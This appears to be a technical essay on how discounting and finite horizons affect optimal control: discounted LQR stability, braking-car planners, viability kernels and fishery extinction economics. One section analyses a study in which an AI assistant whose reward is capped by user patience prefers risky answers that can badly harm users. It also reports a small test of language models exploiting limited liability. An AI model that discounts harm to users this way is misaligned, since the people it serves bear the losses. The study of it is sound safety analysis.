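The right-hand side rises with q. At q = 3 it is 18/42 = 3/7, so the closed loop is stable only if γ exceeds about 0.43. This threshold is only for stability, unlike the Blackwell threshold, above which a discounted optimum stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

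| γ | Factor per step | Growth limit 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 1.83 |
| 0.4 | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| 3/7 | 1 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

At γ = 0.3 the controller chooses u = −2x/3, and the state grows by a third at every step. From x = 1, the first stage cost is 7/3. Each later stage cost is 16/9 times the previous one but has 0.3 times the weight, so each discounted cost is 8/15 of the previous one, and the discounted costs add up to 5. After 24 steps the state is about a thousand times its original size and the stage cost is about 2.3 million, but after discounting, that step adds less than 0.000001 to the total.

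A gradual horizon has an advantage over a window of similar length. At γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is two steps and the loop is stable, while a window of two steps lets the state grow by half at each step. A quarter of the discounted weight lies beyond the second step, where the cost of doing nothing is largest because it quadruples at every step.

The same algebra works for any growth factor a above 1 and any weight r on effort. The threshold is then

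γ = (a − 1)r/(1 + a(a − 1)r)

The smallest γ that stops a deviation from growing rises as effort is penalized more heavily, but never reaches 1/a. So for a system with one state, any γ above 1/a is enough. This condition holds when the weight on the future takes longer to halve than a deviation takes to double. For a slowly growing deviation, it requires an effective horizon longer than about 1.4 doubling times. If a deviation doubles every 100 steps, 1/a is about 0.993, so the common choice γ = 0.99 can leave it growing if effort is penalized heavily enough.

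Gaitsgory and colleagues worked out the extreme case for a = 2, in which the stage cost is u² and does not depend on the state. Applying no control would then minimize the cost, so they required the state to stay between −1 and 1. The best controller that respects this limit multiplies the state by 1/(2γ) at each step, so the system is stable for γ above 1/2. The formula gives the same threshold for very large r.

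### A stable system that a little foresight destabilises

In the one-state system, more foresight always helps, because the factor per step falls steadily as γ rises. With two states this is no longer true. In de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, the first example is a system that settles if left alone. Its matrix A has the rows (−0.97, 0) and (3.88, 0.97), and B is the column (2, −1), so that

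x₁(k+1) = −0.97x₁(k) + 2u(k)  
x₂(k+1) = 3.88x₁(k) + 0.97x₂(k) − u(k)

The stage cost is 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². The optimal controller keeps the system stable when γ is below 0.02 or above 0.12, but destabilises it between those values.

This happens because the controller disturbs a cancellation. Without control, the state (1, 0) moves to (−0.97, 3.88). The second component has grown sharply, but the first has changed sign, and at the next step its effect on the second component cancels that growth exactly. The state becomes (0.94, 0). Every starting state likewise returns to 94% of itself after two steps.

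At γ = 0.05, solving the Bellman equation gives roughly u = 0.133x₁ + 0.017x₂. From (1, 0), this moves the state to (−0.70, 3.75), where both components are smaller in magnitude than without control. But the first component is now too small to cancel the second, so the next state is (0.62, 0.93) instead of (0.94, 0). After discounting, the gain at the first step is worth 0.20 and the damage at the second counts for only 0.004, while the penalty for the push is 0.09. The controller makes the same trade at every step, and in the long run the state grows by about 2.6% a step.

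So a little foresight can be worse than none, for the same reason as in the chain of six masses under receding-horizon control. At γ = 0 the controller leaves the system to settle. At 0.05 it acts but gives almost no weight to the harm its action does later, and at 0.2 it gives that harm enough weight.

Few engineers would choose a γ as low as 0.05, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 1.05 steps. But the example shows that a system that is stable by itself is not necessarily safe with every discount factor, and that raising γ does not always make a loop more stable.

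### Testing stability with the value function

An engineer who knows A and B can compute the optimal controller and check directly whether the closed loop is stable. A learning algorithm often has only an estimate of the value function, so it is useful to know when that function proves the real system stable. Write V(x) for the lowest discounted cost from x, and ℓ for the stage cost under the optimal action. The Bellman equation V(x) = ℓ + γV(next state) rearranges to

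V(next state) − V(x) = [ (1 − γ)·V(x) − ℓ ]/γ

V therefore falls along the real system exactly when V(x) is less than ℓ/(1−γ), the present stage cost times the effective horizon. The two sides would be equal if the stage cost never changed, so V falls exactly when the discounted average of future costs is lower than the present cost.

For the one-state system, this test gives the exact answer, 3/7. With more states it can be far too strict, because a state may have to get worse before it gets better. In the example from de Brusse and colleagues, the surge raises the stage cost from 2 to about 47 in one step if the controller does nothing. V therefore rises during the surge unless there is almost no discounting, so the test succeeds only when γ is at least 0.97.

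De Brusse and colleagues found a weaker condition that succeeds from 0.30 up. Their proof supposes that some deviation fails to shrink in the closed loop and derives a contradiction from the equation that V satisfies, without requiring V to fall. They also give an exact test, which adds to V a quadratic correction that may be negative. This test recovers the true range, below 0.02 and above 0.12. However, a suitable correction exists exactly when the loop is stable, so finding one is as hard as proving stability directly.

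Gaitsgory and colleagues use a cruder test that doesn't require knowing the optimal action. It compares V with the lowest stage cost available in each state, as cost controllability does in receding-horizon control. If V(x) is at most C times that cost for every state x, an effective horizon longer than C guarantees stability. One of their examples has two state variables that each double at every step. The first feeds into the second, and each has its own input.

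| System | Loop is stable for γ | V falls for γ | Cruder test succeeds for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | above 0.43 | above 0.43 | above 0.90 |
| Two doubling states | above 0.31 | above 0.33 | above 0.85 |
| Two states with a surge | below 0.02, above 0.12 | above 0.97 | no lower than 0.97 |

In all three systems, somebody who relied on the cruder test would choose an effective horizon several times longer than stability requires.

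### Stabilising controllers close to the optimum

The simplest remedy is to raise γ, but there may be reasons to keep it fixed. De Brusse and colleagues mention that the nature of a problem can determine its discount factor, and that a low γ helps when learning from limited data. For these cases they construct controllers that stabilise the real system while staying close to the discounted optimum.

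Both of their direct methods use convex optimisation, for which standard solvers reliably find the best solution. The first method searches for a linear control law and two quadratic functions. One function gives an upper bound on the discounted cost from a chosen starting state, and the solver minimises this bound. The other must decrease as the real system evolves, which guarantees stability. The second method leaves out the cost and searches for a stabilising law whose coefficients are as close as possible to those of the optimal law.

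In the example with the surge, with (1, 1) as the starting state, the first method's cost was up to 30% above the optimum, depending on γ. The second method's cost was less than 0.1% above the optimum at every γ, and differed from it only where the optimal law was unstable. Sixteen other starting states gave similar results.

Stabilising the loop sacrifices little performance here because the optimal loop is only slightly unstable, so a small change to the control law is enough. The sacrifice can be much larger in the one-state system, where any stabilising law has to use at least the effort u = −x, which holds the state constant. As γ falls further below the threshold, the agent has to give up more of its own objective for stability. By the discounted measure, u = −x is 0.5% worse than the optimum at γ = 0.4, 14% worse at γ = 0.3 and 67% worse at γ = 0.2.

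A third method starts from a stabilising law and improves it with a modified form of policy iteration. Standard policy iteration computes the cost of the current policy, picks the best action in each state assuming the old policy is followed afterwards, and repeats. The modified version moves only part of the way from the old law to the new one, with a step small enough to keep the real loop stable. De Brusse and colleagues prove that such a step always exists and that the discounted cost never rises. At γ = 0.1 in their example, the algorithm came very close to the optimal value function within 40 rounds, but it cannot reach the optimum because the optimal law is unstable.

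Discounted costs can be finite even when the system is unstable, which also makes policy iteration easier to start. Without a discount, policy iteration must start from a stabilising policy, because any other policy may have an infinite cost. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (de Brusse, Granzotto and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy whose stage cost grows by at most a factor of *a* per step has a finite discounted cost for every γ below 1/*a*. In the one-state system, the cost quadruples each step under a policy of doing nothing, so that policy is a valid starting point for γ below 1/4. A common procedure starts with a low γ for this reason and raises it towards 1 as the policy improves.

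### Why a discount factor close to 1 is enough

The linear examples have exact thresholds, but most real systems are nonlinear. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves that a γ close enough to 1 stabilises nonlinear systems under two main assumptions.

The first is a looser form of cost controllability: the lowest discounted cost from a state must stay below some function of its distance from the target, and the same function must work for every γ. The second is detectability, which the receding-horizon proofs also used. Formally, there must be a function W, which is never negative, such that

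W(next state) − W(x) ≤ −b(distance of x from the target) + ℓ(x, u)

where b is zero at the target and grows without limit away from it. (Postoyan and colleagues allow a function of ℓ in place of ℓ itself.) If the stage cost stays near zero while the state is far away, W has to keep falling, which it cannot do forever.

Granzotto's version of the proof adds W to the value function. The sum Y = V + W satisfies

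Y(next state) − Y(x) ≤ [ −b(distance) + (1 − γ)·Y(x) ]/γ

The first term in the brackets lowers Y, and the second, which comes from discounting, raises it. The second term vanishes as γ approaches 1.

It may not vanish equally fast everywhere. b may be much smaller than Y far from the target, or very close to it, for instance if the stage cost is almost flat there. The general result is therefore weaker than full stability. For any bounded set of starting states and any tolerance, there is a threshold below 1 such that, if γ is above it, the state comes within that tolerance of the target and stays there. A larger set or a smaller tolerance may require a higher γ.

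Under stronger assumptions, the system converges to the target itself. In their 2024 work on policy iteration, de Brusse and colleagues use the condition that (1−γ) times the bound on V is at most b at every distance. In the one-state system, W can be zero, b is x² and the bound on V is 10.3x², so a γ of about 0.903 is sufficient. The true threshold is less than half of that.

Gaitsgory and colleagues extended the theory to objectives that the detectability assumption excludes, such as maximising output, where the stage cost is negative. They simulated a chemical reactor controlled to produce as much of one substance as possible. With γ = 0.999, the paths looked the same as without discounting and ended within about a thousandth of the best steady state. With γ = 0.9 and 0.8, the reactor still settled, but visibly away from the best steady state.

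### Random disturbances

If random disturbances hit the system at every step, the state never comes to rest, and the undiscounted cost of any policy is usually infinite. Discounting makes the cost finite, but the value function grows roughly like c/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1, where c is the average cost per step from the noise. The assumption that one bound on V works for every γ therefore fails.

Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*, replace it with a bound on what remains after subtracting c/(1−γ). They also require detectability only on average and up to a constant. Under these and some technical assumptions, they prove that for γ close enough to 1, the state enters a region around the target within a known time with arbitrarily high probability. The noise determines the size of the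 region, which is larger if the controller is only nearly optimal.

This property, called recurrence, is weaker than stability. Moldenhauer and colleagues borrow an analogy from earlier work, in which a robot walking on random rough ground will certainly fall eventually, but keeps returning to its walking postures until then. A γ closer to 1 postpones the expected failure.

For linear systems, the guarantees can be stronger. *Stability Analysis of Stochastic Optimal Control* (Granzotto, Postoyan and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which the mean square of the state stays bounded for every γ close enough to 1, and tighter conditions for one fixed γ. Additive noise does not change the optimal control law of a linear system with quadratic cost, so the threshold of the one-state system remains 3/7. But if each step adds independent noise with variance 1, the long-run variance of the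 state rises from 1.3 without discounting to 4.2 at γ = 0.5 and 12 at γ = 0.45, and it grows without limit as γ falls towards 3/7.

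## Irreversible outcomes just beyond the horizon

The controllers described so far fail gradually, and an engineer who notices the growing oscillation can still step in. In other systems, a single choice can make disaster unavoidable, even though every outcome within the agent's planning horizon still looks acceptable.

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a wall, with maximum braking of 6 m/s², needs 5 seconds and 30²/(2·6) = 75 metres to stop. If its planner looks only 2.5 seconds ahead and accepts any plan that avoids the wall during that time, it still finds an acceptable plan 60 metres from the wall, because full braking covers only 30·2.5 − ½·6·2.5² = 56.25 metres in 2.5 seconds. But that plan leaves the car 3.75 metres from the wall at 15 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes another 18.75 metres. A collision is therefore already certain at 60 metres, and even with full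 braking from there, the car hits the wall at 13.4 m/s.

A planner designed to arrive quickly gets closer still, holding its speed until the wall is 56.25 metres away, the last point at which it finds an acceptable plan, and then braking fully. A tenth of a second later the wall is 53.28 metres away, but full braking would cover 54.75 metres in the next 2.5 seconds. No acceptable plan exists, so the optimiser returns nothing and the car switches to whatever fallback its engineers have provided. If the fallback is to keep braking, the car hits the wall at 15 m/s.

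### How far ahead the car's planner must look

Write v for the speed, b for the braking rate and T for the horizon. As long as T is shorter than v/b, full braking covers vT − bT²/2 within the window, while the car needs v²/(2b) to stop. The difference is

v²/(2b) − vT + bT²/2 = (v − bT)²/(2b)

If the planning horizon T is too short, there is a stretch of road on which the planner accepts the car's position even though the car can no longer stop before the wall. The length of this stretch falls to zero when T reaches v/b, the car's speed divided by its braking rate, which is 5 seconds in this example. With a shorter horizon, a planner that delays braking until the last moment it considers acceptable hits the wall at speed v − bT.

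| Horizon | Closest distance with an acceptable plan | Road on which it accepts a certain collision | Speed at impact if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 27 m | 48 m | 24 m/s |
| 2.5 s | 56.25 m | 18.75 m | 15 m/s |
| 4 s | 72 m | 3 m | 6 m/s |
| 5 s | 75 m | 0 | no impact |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses a similar example and gives the same upper limit on how far ahead the agent must look to avoid a collision, which is the time the car takes to stop. That time depends on the road as well as the car. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1.5 m/s², stopping takes 20 seconds and 300 metres. A planner that looks 5 seconds ahead would fail there, even if it had passed every test on dry roads.

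A planner can use a shorter horizon if it applies a stricter test. Suppose it checks whether the car would hit the wall by holding its current speed for the whole horizon, and brakes fully as soon as the answer is yes. At 30 m/s the car covers 75 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it stops in time with half the horizon. *Bridging the Gap Between Safety and Real-Time Performance in Receding-Horizon Trajectory Design* (2018) sets a robot's horizon by a similar rule, which also allows for the time the robot spends computing its next plan. If the car needs half a second to compute its plan, its horizon has to be 3 seconds.

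The stopping time is enough only because a stationary car in front of a wall stays safe forever. Stopping may not help if the obstacles move. In the simulations of *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024), robots could bring their joints to rest in about 2.9 steps, but those that relied on braking as their backup plan soon collided with moving obstacles. Longer backup plans reduced the collisions by leaving time to get out of the way, but beyond five steps the computation took longer than the motion it simulated.

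### States from which every action fails

In robotics, the car at 60 metres is in an inevitable collision state, meaning that no collision has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Removing all such states from the collision-free ones leaves the viability kernel, a term from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. The kernel contains every state from which some sequence of actions satisfies the constraints forever. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works it out for a vehicle in front of a wall. It consists of the states in which the vehicle is stationary or moving away, and those in which its distance from the wall is at least v²/(2b).

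A set of states is control-invariant if, from each state in it, some action leads to a state in the set. The viability kernel has this property, because the first action of a plan that is safe forever leads to a state from which the rest of the plan is safe forever. It is also the largest control-invariant set that satisfies the constraints, since any state from which an agent can satisfy them forever is in the kernel by definition.

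One can approach the kernel by elimination:

1. Start with all states that satisfy the constraints.
2. Remove every state from which all actions lead out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

After N rounds, the remaining states are exactly those in which an N-step planner finds an acceptable plan, so a finite horizon is enough if the elimination ends after finitely many rounds. For a car with a top speed of 30 m/s, the elimination ends after five seconds' worth of steps.

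For some systems, no finite horizon rules out every state from which failure is inevitable. Take the one-state system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) again, but limit u to between −1 and 1 and require x to stay between −10 and 10. At x = 1, the action u = −1 holds the state where it is. Above 1, the excess over 1 doubles at every step even with the best action, so x must eventually pass 10. An N-step planner nevertheless accepts every x up to 1 + 9/2^N, which is 5.5 for one step, 1.28 for five and 1.009 for ten. As N grows, the range of such states that it accepts soon becomes so narrow that an agent is unlikely to land in it by accident, but an agent that gets more reward at a higher x has a reason to go there.

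### Why a terminal constraint can replace a longer horizon

A planner is recursively feasible if, whenever it finds a plan that satisfies its constraints, it will also find one at every later step. The car's 2.5-second planner lacks this property. The standard way to ensure it is a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end in a control-invariant set of permitted states.

The proof builds each new plan from the old one. After carrying out the first action, the planner could follow the remaining N−1 actions, which end in the terminal set. Some action then keeps the state in that set, and adding it gives a new N-step plan that satisfies every constraint. This works for any N. In the one-state system, a planner that looks one step ahead and requires the next state to lie between −1 and 1 is safe forever from any start in that range. Without that constraint, even looking a thousand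 steps ahead would not guarantee this.

For the car, the simplest terminal set is standing still. This is safe but restrictive, because with a 2.5-second horizon a plan can end at rest only if the car is travelling at 15 m/s or less. The car would be limited to half its speed even on an empty road. The least restrictive choice is the viability kernel, which requires each plan to end with enough road left to stop. At 60 metres, the planner finds no acceptable plan, because even full braking would leave only 3.75 metres at the end of the horizon and the car would need 18.75 metres to stop. At 75 metres or more, it finds one. The car therefore begins to brake exactly where it would with a 5-second horizon.

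A terminal value is weaker in this respect because, as Derajić points out, it penalizes a bad final state but cannot exclude it. With a large enough weight, it can still secure recursive feasibility from many starting states, as with the weighted tails of Perez and colleagues. It also helps a short-horizon planner perform well. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned estimate of long-run reward to the end of each plan and relies on a separate backup controller for safety. In one simulated task, a planner with a horizon of 5 steps earned much more reward than one with a single step and triggered the backup less often. A horizon of 9 steps eventually gave the same performance as 5.

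Recursive feasibility does not help a car that starts 60 metres from the wall. In *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026) stress that it guarantees later plans only if a first plan exists. They propose testing the finished controller instead, for planners that predict with a linear approximation of the system. One search looks for a permitted state in which the planner has no plan. Another looks for a permitted state from which the planner's action leads outside the permitted set. The second search uses the true equations of motion, because the approximation may predict a safe next state when the real next state is unsafe. If neither search finds such a state, the planner finds a plan at every step from every permitted state.

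Engineers can apply this test without building a terminal constraint into the controller, but they still have to work out which states are safe. A set can pass only if it is control-invariant. If the permitted set were all positions in front of the wall, for example, the first search would fail at once on a car one metre from the wall at full speed.

### What the designer has to know

A terminal constraint reduces the computation needed during operation, but the designer has to know the car's braking rate in advance. Suppose the constraint assumes 6 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It begins to brake 75 metres from the wall, needs 112.5 metres to stop, and hits the wall at 17.3 m/s. A longer horizon with the same wrong braking rate would fail in the same way. Assuming 4 m/s² would make the car safe on both surfaces, but it would then brake earlier than necessary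 on dry roads.

The designer also needs to know about obstacles beyond the end of the plan, or at least be sure of detecting them in time. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) proves that when obstacles move, a robot's sensors must reach a distance equal to the highest possible closing speed multiplied by the total time needed to compute and execute a plan, plus a small margin. For a car with 5-second plans, half a second of computation and oncoming traffic as fast as itself, the sensors must reach 330 metres.

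Even with perfect information, the viability kernel is hard to compute. According to Derajić, the usual method works on a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes impractical beyond five or six. Each solution takes seconds to minutes to compute and is valid for only one arrangement of obstacles, but a moving robot keeps finding new obstacles.

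Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solved examples to estimate the kernel from what a robot currently detects. In most of these designs, the network estimates a nonnegative correction for speed and limited steering, and the planner subtracts it from the distance to the nearest obstacle to get the safety margin. Even a badly wrong correction therefore can't make the planner treat a place with a known obstacle as safe. But if the correction is too small, the planner can accept a state from which a collision is inevitable, so recursive feasibility is no longer guaranteed. In simulations and on real robots, planners with the learned terminal constraint avoided collisions better than planners that checked only distances, and the gain was largest at short horizons.

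### Penalties that must grow with the delay

Designers often know which outcomes are unacceptable without knowing which states make them inevitable. For an agent that discounts, Thomas and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty on the unacceptable outcomes can be sufficient. They assume that disaster follows within at most H steps once it has become inevitable, and that the agent then receives −C at every step forever. If ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, a fatal action is worth at most

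[ r_max·(1 − γ^H) − C·γ^H ]/(1 − γ)

while a safe action is worth at least r_min/(1−γ). The safe action is always better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For the car, with ten steps a second, H is 50. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty per step must exceed 0.65 for γ = 0.99, 193 for γ = 0.9 and about 10¹⁵ for γ = 0.5.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated walking and running robots, with γ = 0.99 and a learned model that predicted 10 steps ahead. Their algorithm earned rewards similar to those of other methods with far fewer falls and other violations. They kept the predictions short because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction, so the model's errors compound. Their proof assumes that disaster follows soon after it becomes inevitable, so it doesn't cover the one-state system above or resources that run down over decades.

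### Losses that end with the agent

The car's planner ignores the collision because it falls outside the planning window. But even an agent that foresees ruin perfectly can count only part of the loss, because its rewards stop when it is ruined. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this with a survival bandit in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among actions with random rewards. In a survival bandit, the agent also adds each reward R to a budget B, and the process ends when the budget reaches zero.

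The agent can't lose more than it has, so it counts each reward as max(−B, R). Its value for an action is

Q(B, a) = E[ max(−B, R) ] + E[ V(next budget) ]

where V, the value of the remaining steps, is zero once the budget is gone. The first term makes the agent take risks, because someone else bears any loss beyond B. Economists call this limited liability, after the shareholders of a company, who can lose only what they invested. The second term makes the agent cautious, because ruin also ends all future rewards.

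Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the satisfaction a user has built up during a conversation. When it runs out, the user leaves. A satisfied user is worth 10 to the assistant, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant has three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Expected reward counted at a budget of 10 |
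|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme, very detailed | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, both bad outcomes count as −10. The moderate answer is worth 0.9·10 − 0.1·10 = 8 and the extreme one is worth 0.95·10 − 0.05·10 = 9. An assistant with one step left therefore gives the extreme answer. It would make the same choice if the worst outcome were −1,000,000 instead of −100. It prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

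### How the choice changes with a longer horizon

Either bad outcome ends the conversation, so the assistant loses more future reward when more steps remain. At a budget of 10, the moderate answer is still never the best choice, because it leads to a bad outcome twice as often as the extreme answer does. The alternative to the extreme answer is to ask for more detail, which carries no risk but earns only 1.

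The extreme answer earns 8 more on average than asking at the current step. If it succeeds, the budget rises to 20 instead of 11, which saves nine more rounds of asking. Once the budget exceeds 20, a single moderate answer can't end the conversation, so the assistant can earn about 7 a round instead of 1. The nine rounds saved are therefore worth about 54, and the total advantage is about 62. But the extreme answer also carries a 5% chance of losing all later rewards. That risk cancels the advantage when those rewards are worth about 1,240, which takes roughly 180 further steps. This fits the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the agent stops choosing the risky action between horizons of 100 and 200 steps.

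They also estimate, in general terms, how much extra horizon an agent needs before a safer action becomes the better choice. It is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's current position divided by the difference in the two actions' chances of surviving the next step. The estimate gives no exact number of steps, but it implies that an agent needs a longer horizon to avoid a rarer disaster, even when the expected harm is the same. Suppose the extreme answer had a 0.1% chance of −5,000 instead of a 5% chance of −100. At a budget of 10, the assistant would need about 9,000 remaining steps, instead of 180, before it stopped giving that answer.

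A long horizon can also make the assistant more cautious than its user would like. Starting from a budget of 10, it asks for more detail eleven times before it risks a moderate answer. This is sensible if the user would leave after one bad answer, but otherwise it is tiresome. The conflict disappears if the budget is large enough for the assistant to survive the worst outcome at every remaining step, because it would then choose the answer with the highest true expected reward.

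Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a similar problem in a small informal test. Each model started with $1 and chose between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. In a three-round game, starting with gold gives the higher expected final wealth, $6.88 against $6.50, because a player with $1 can lose only $1. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better.

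The three reasoning models (OpenAI o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) took advantage of limited liability by choosing gold in the short game, and chose silver in the long one. When told to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too, as did the two models without explicit reasoning.

### Changing the rewards or the horizon

Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse two remedies mathematically but do not test them in experiments. The first is for the designer to change the rewards. A larger penalty for the bad outcome fails, because the agent counts the penalty only up to its remaining budget. A bonus for an outcome that only the safe action produces can work. For example, with one step left and a budget of 10, asking for more detail becomes the best choice if the outcome with a neutral user earns a bonus of more than 8. The bonus can depend on the budget, so the designer can omit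 it when the user has plenty of patience left. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus always works if some action shares no possible outcome with the dangerous action.

They add that if the assistant could not ask for more detail, no change to the rewards could rule out the extreme answer at low budgets. In their example, however, a bonus of more than 20 for a dissatisfied user would make the moderate answer better than the extreme one. That bonus would also reward the assistant for dissatisfying people, which the designer did not want.

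The second remedy is a longer horizon, which requires more computation. It also works only indirectly. The assistant becomes careful because it has more of its own reward to lose, and it still gives no weight to the harm beyond its budget.

A more direct solution is to give ruin a negative terminal value equal in size to the part of the loss that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 10, this adds −10 after an outcome of −20 and −90 after an outcome of −100. The expected rewards return to 1, 7 and 4.5, and the assistant gives the moderate answer even with one step left. However, the designer must be able to measure the excess loss, and a user who has left the conversation no longer reports how much the last answer harmed them.

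## Stocks that renew more slowly than their owner discounts

The owner of a fishery or a whale population may find that the best plan is to kill the last animal, even when the owner looks ahead without limit and correctly foresees every effect of the harvest. This can happen when the stock grows more slowly than the owner discounts the future. The car in the previous example, by contrast, hits the wall because the collision lies beyond its planner's horizon.

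Economists traditionally blamed overfishing on competition. In an open fishery, another crew will catch any fish that one crew spares, so even a patient crew gains nothing by waiting. A sole owner has no such rivals, but in *The Economics of Overexploitation* (1973), the mathematician Colin Clark argued that even this owner may have too little reason to look after the stock. The University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007) quotes his claim that a corporate owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

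### When a stock is worth keeping

Let x be the size of the stock and F(x) its natural growth per year. In the logistic model,

F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K)

where K is the capacity, the size at which an unharvested stock stops growing. A small stock grows at nearly the rate r. Growth is greatest at K/2, where it equals rK/4. Fisheries managers call this amount the maximum sustainable yield, because it is the largest catch that can continue forever.

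Suppose the owner sells each animal at a fixed price p, pays nothing to catch it, and discounts at a yearly rate δ. Income t years away then has weight e^(−δt), so the discount factor γ for a one-year step is e^(−δ).

The harvest h is whatever part of the growth does not go into changing the stock, so h = F(x) − dx/dt. Substituting this into the owner's discounted income and integrating by parts gives

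∫ e^(−δt)·p·h dt = p·x(0) + p·∫ e^(−δt)·[F(x) − δx] dt

The first term on the right is the income from selling the whole stock today. The integral is what the owner gains or loses by keeping some of it: the growth of the animals left alive, minus the interest that their sale would have earned. The owner therefore does best to hold the stock at the size that maximises F(x) − δx. At that size, marginal growth equals the discount rate:

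F′(x) = r·(1 − 2x/K) = δ

which gives an optimal stock of

x* = (K/2)·(1 − δ/r)

The price cancels out because a higher price raises the value of today's and tomorrow's catch in the same proportion, so it gives the owner no reason to wait. For a given capacity, the best stock level depends only on the ratio δ/r. If δ is at least r, F(x) − δx is negative for every stock above zero, and the best plan is to harvest everything.

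The ratio δ/r is the stock's time scale divided by the owner's horizon. A small stock takes 1/r years to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, while the owner's effective horizon is about 1/δ years. Extinction becomes optimal when the stock's growth time is at least as long as the owner's horizon. In terms of the discount factor, the stock survives only if γ exceeds 1/a, where a is the factor by which a small stock multiplies in a year. The same inequality guaranteed that a discounting controller would stabilise a system with one state. In both cases, the distant effects of growth matter much today only if growth outpaces discounting.

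### Two species under one owner

Suppose one company owns a whale population that grows at 5% a year and a fish stock that grows at 100% a year, and discounts future income from both at 10% a year.

If the ocean can support 100,000 whales and 50,000 are alive, a whaling company can take 1,250 a year forever. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth as much as 12,500 whales sold today. Killing all 50,000 now is worth four times as much. Keeping a smaller population is also less profitable than killing them all, because even the last few whales multiply at no more than 5% a year, while the money from selling them grows at 10%.

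The same company keeps the fish at 45% of capacity. If that capacity is 100,000 tonnes, reducing the stock from 50,000 to 45,000 tonnes yields a one-time catch of 5,000 tonnes and lowers the yearly catch from 25,000 to 24,750. The lost 250 tonnes a year are worth 2,500 tonnes today, so the company gains from the reduction. It would lose more than it gained by reducing the stock further.

| Growth rate of the stock | δ = 2% | δ = 5% | δ = 10% | δ = 20% |
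|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (whales) | 30% of capacity | extinct | extinct | extinct |
| 20% | 45% | 37.5% | 25% | extinct |
| 100% (fish) | 49% | 47.5% | 45% | 40% |

The company is equally patient with both species. An observer who saw only its fishery would think the company managed it carefully, and would learn little about how it was going to treat the whales.

### What harvest costs change

Catching the last animals is rarely free, so Clark also considered a cost per animal, c(x), that rises as the stock shrinks. The same derivation now gives

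d/dx [ (p − c(x))·F(x) ] = δ·(p − c(x))

The left side is the extra yearly profit from leaving one more animal in the water, and the right side is the yearly interest on the profit from catching it now. The owner has a second reason to leave animals alive, because a denser stock makes all later catches cheaper.

In a second paper from 1973, *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species*, Clark gave two conditions under which a sole owner would still choose extinction. The owner must be able to catch the last animals at a profit (p > c(0)), and the discount rate must exceed the growth rate by enough.

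A discount rate δ of 2r is always sufficient if the cost per animal rises faster and faster as the stock thins out. Growth is always below r·x, so maintaining a stock x earns a yearly profit of less than r·x·(p − c(x)). If the owner instead catches the whole stock, the profit per animal falls from p − c(x), slowly at first and then faster, but never below zero, so the total profit is at least half of x·(p − c(x)). With δ at 2r or more, the yearly interest on that total exceeds the yearly profit from any stock the owner could keep. The whales just meet this condition, with r at 5% and δ at 10%.

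Many fisheries fail the first condition. If an hour of fishing catches a fixed share of the stock, then halving the stock doubles the cost per fish, and the cost rises without limit as the stock approaches zero. Let y be the stock as a share of capacity, and z the share at which a catch only just covers its cost. The rule then becomes

r·(1 + z − 2y) = δ·(1 − z/y)

For the company with the two species and a discount rate of 10%, this gives:

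| Stock at which fishing stops paying | Whales (5%) | Fish (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| No harvest costs | extinct | 45% of capacity |
| 2% of capacity | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 29% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% | 68% |

Moderate costs are enough to save the whales, and they keep the fish above the level that gives the largest catch. With low costs, the whales survive in the model at 4% of capacity, but a real population that small may not survive a bad year. Better sonar or cheaper fuel would lower a fishery's costs and move it up the table, even if its owner were just as patient as before.

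### The dispute over real fisheries

Whether Clark's result matters in practice therefore depends on how much it costs to fish when stocks are low. Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn, in *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited* (2007), estimated the most profitable stock for four fisheries: bigeye and yellowfin tuna in the western and central Pacific, and northern tiger prawns and orange roughy in Australia. In all four, it was larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even for orange roughy, which is long-lived and grows slowly and so should be the most vulnerable to discounting.

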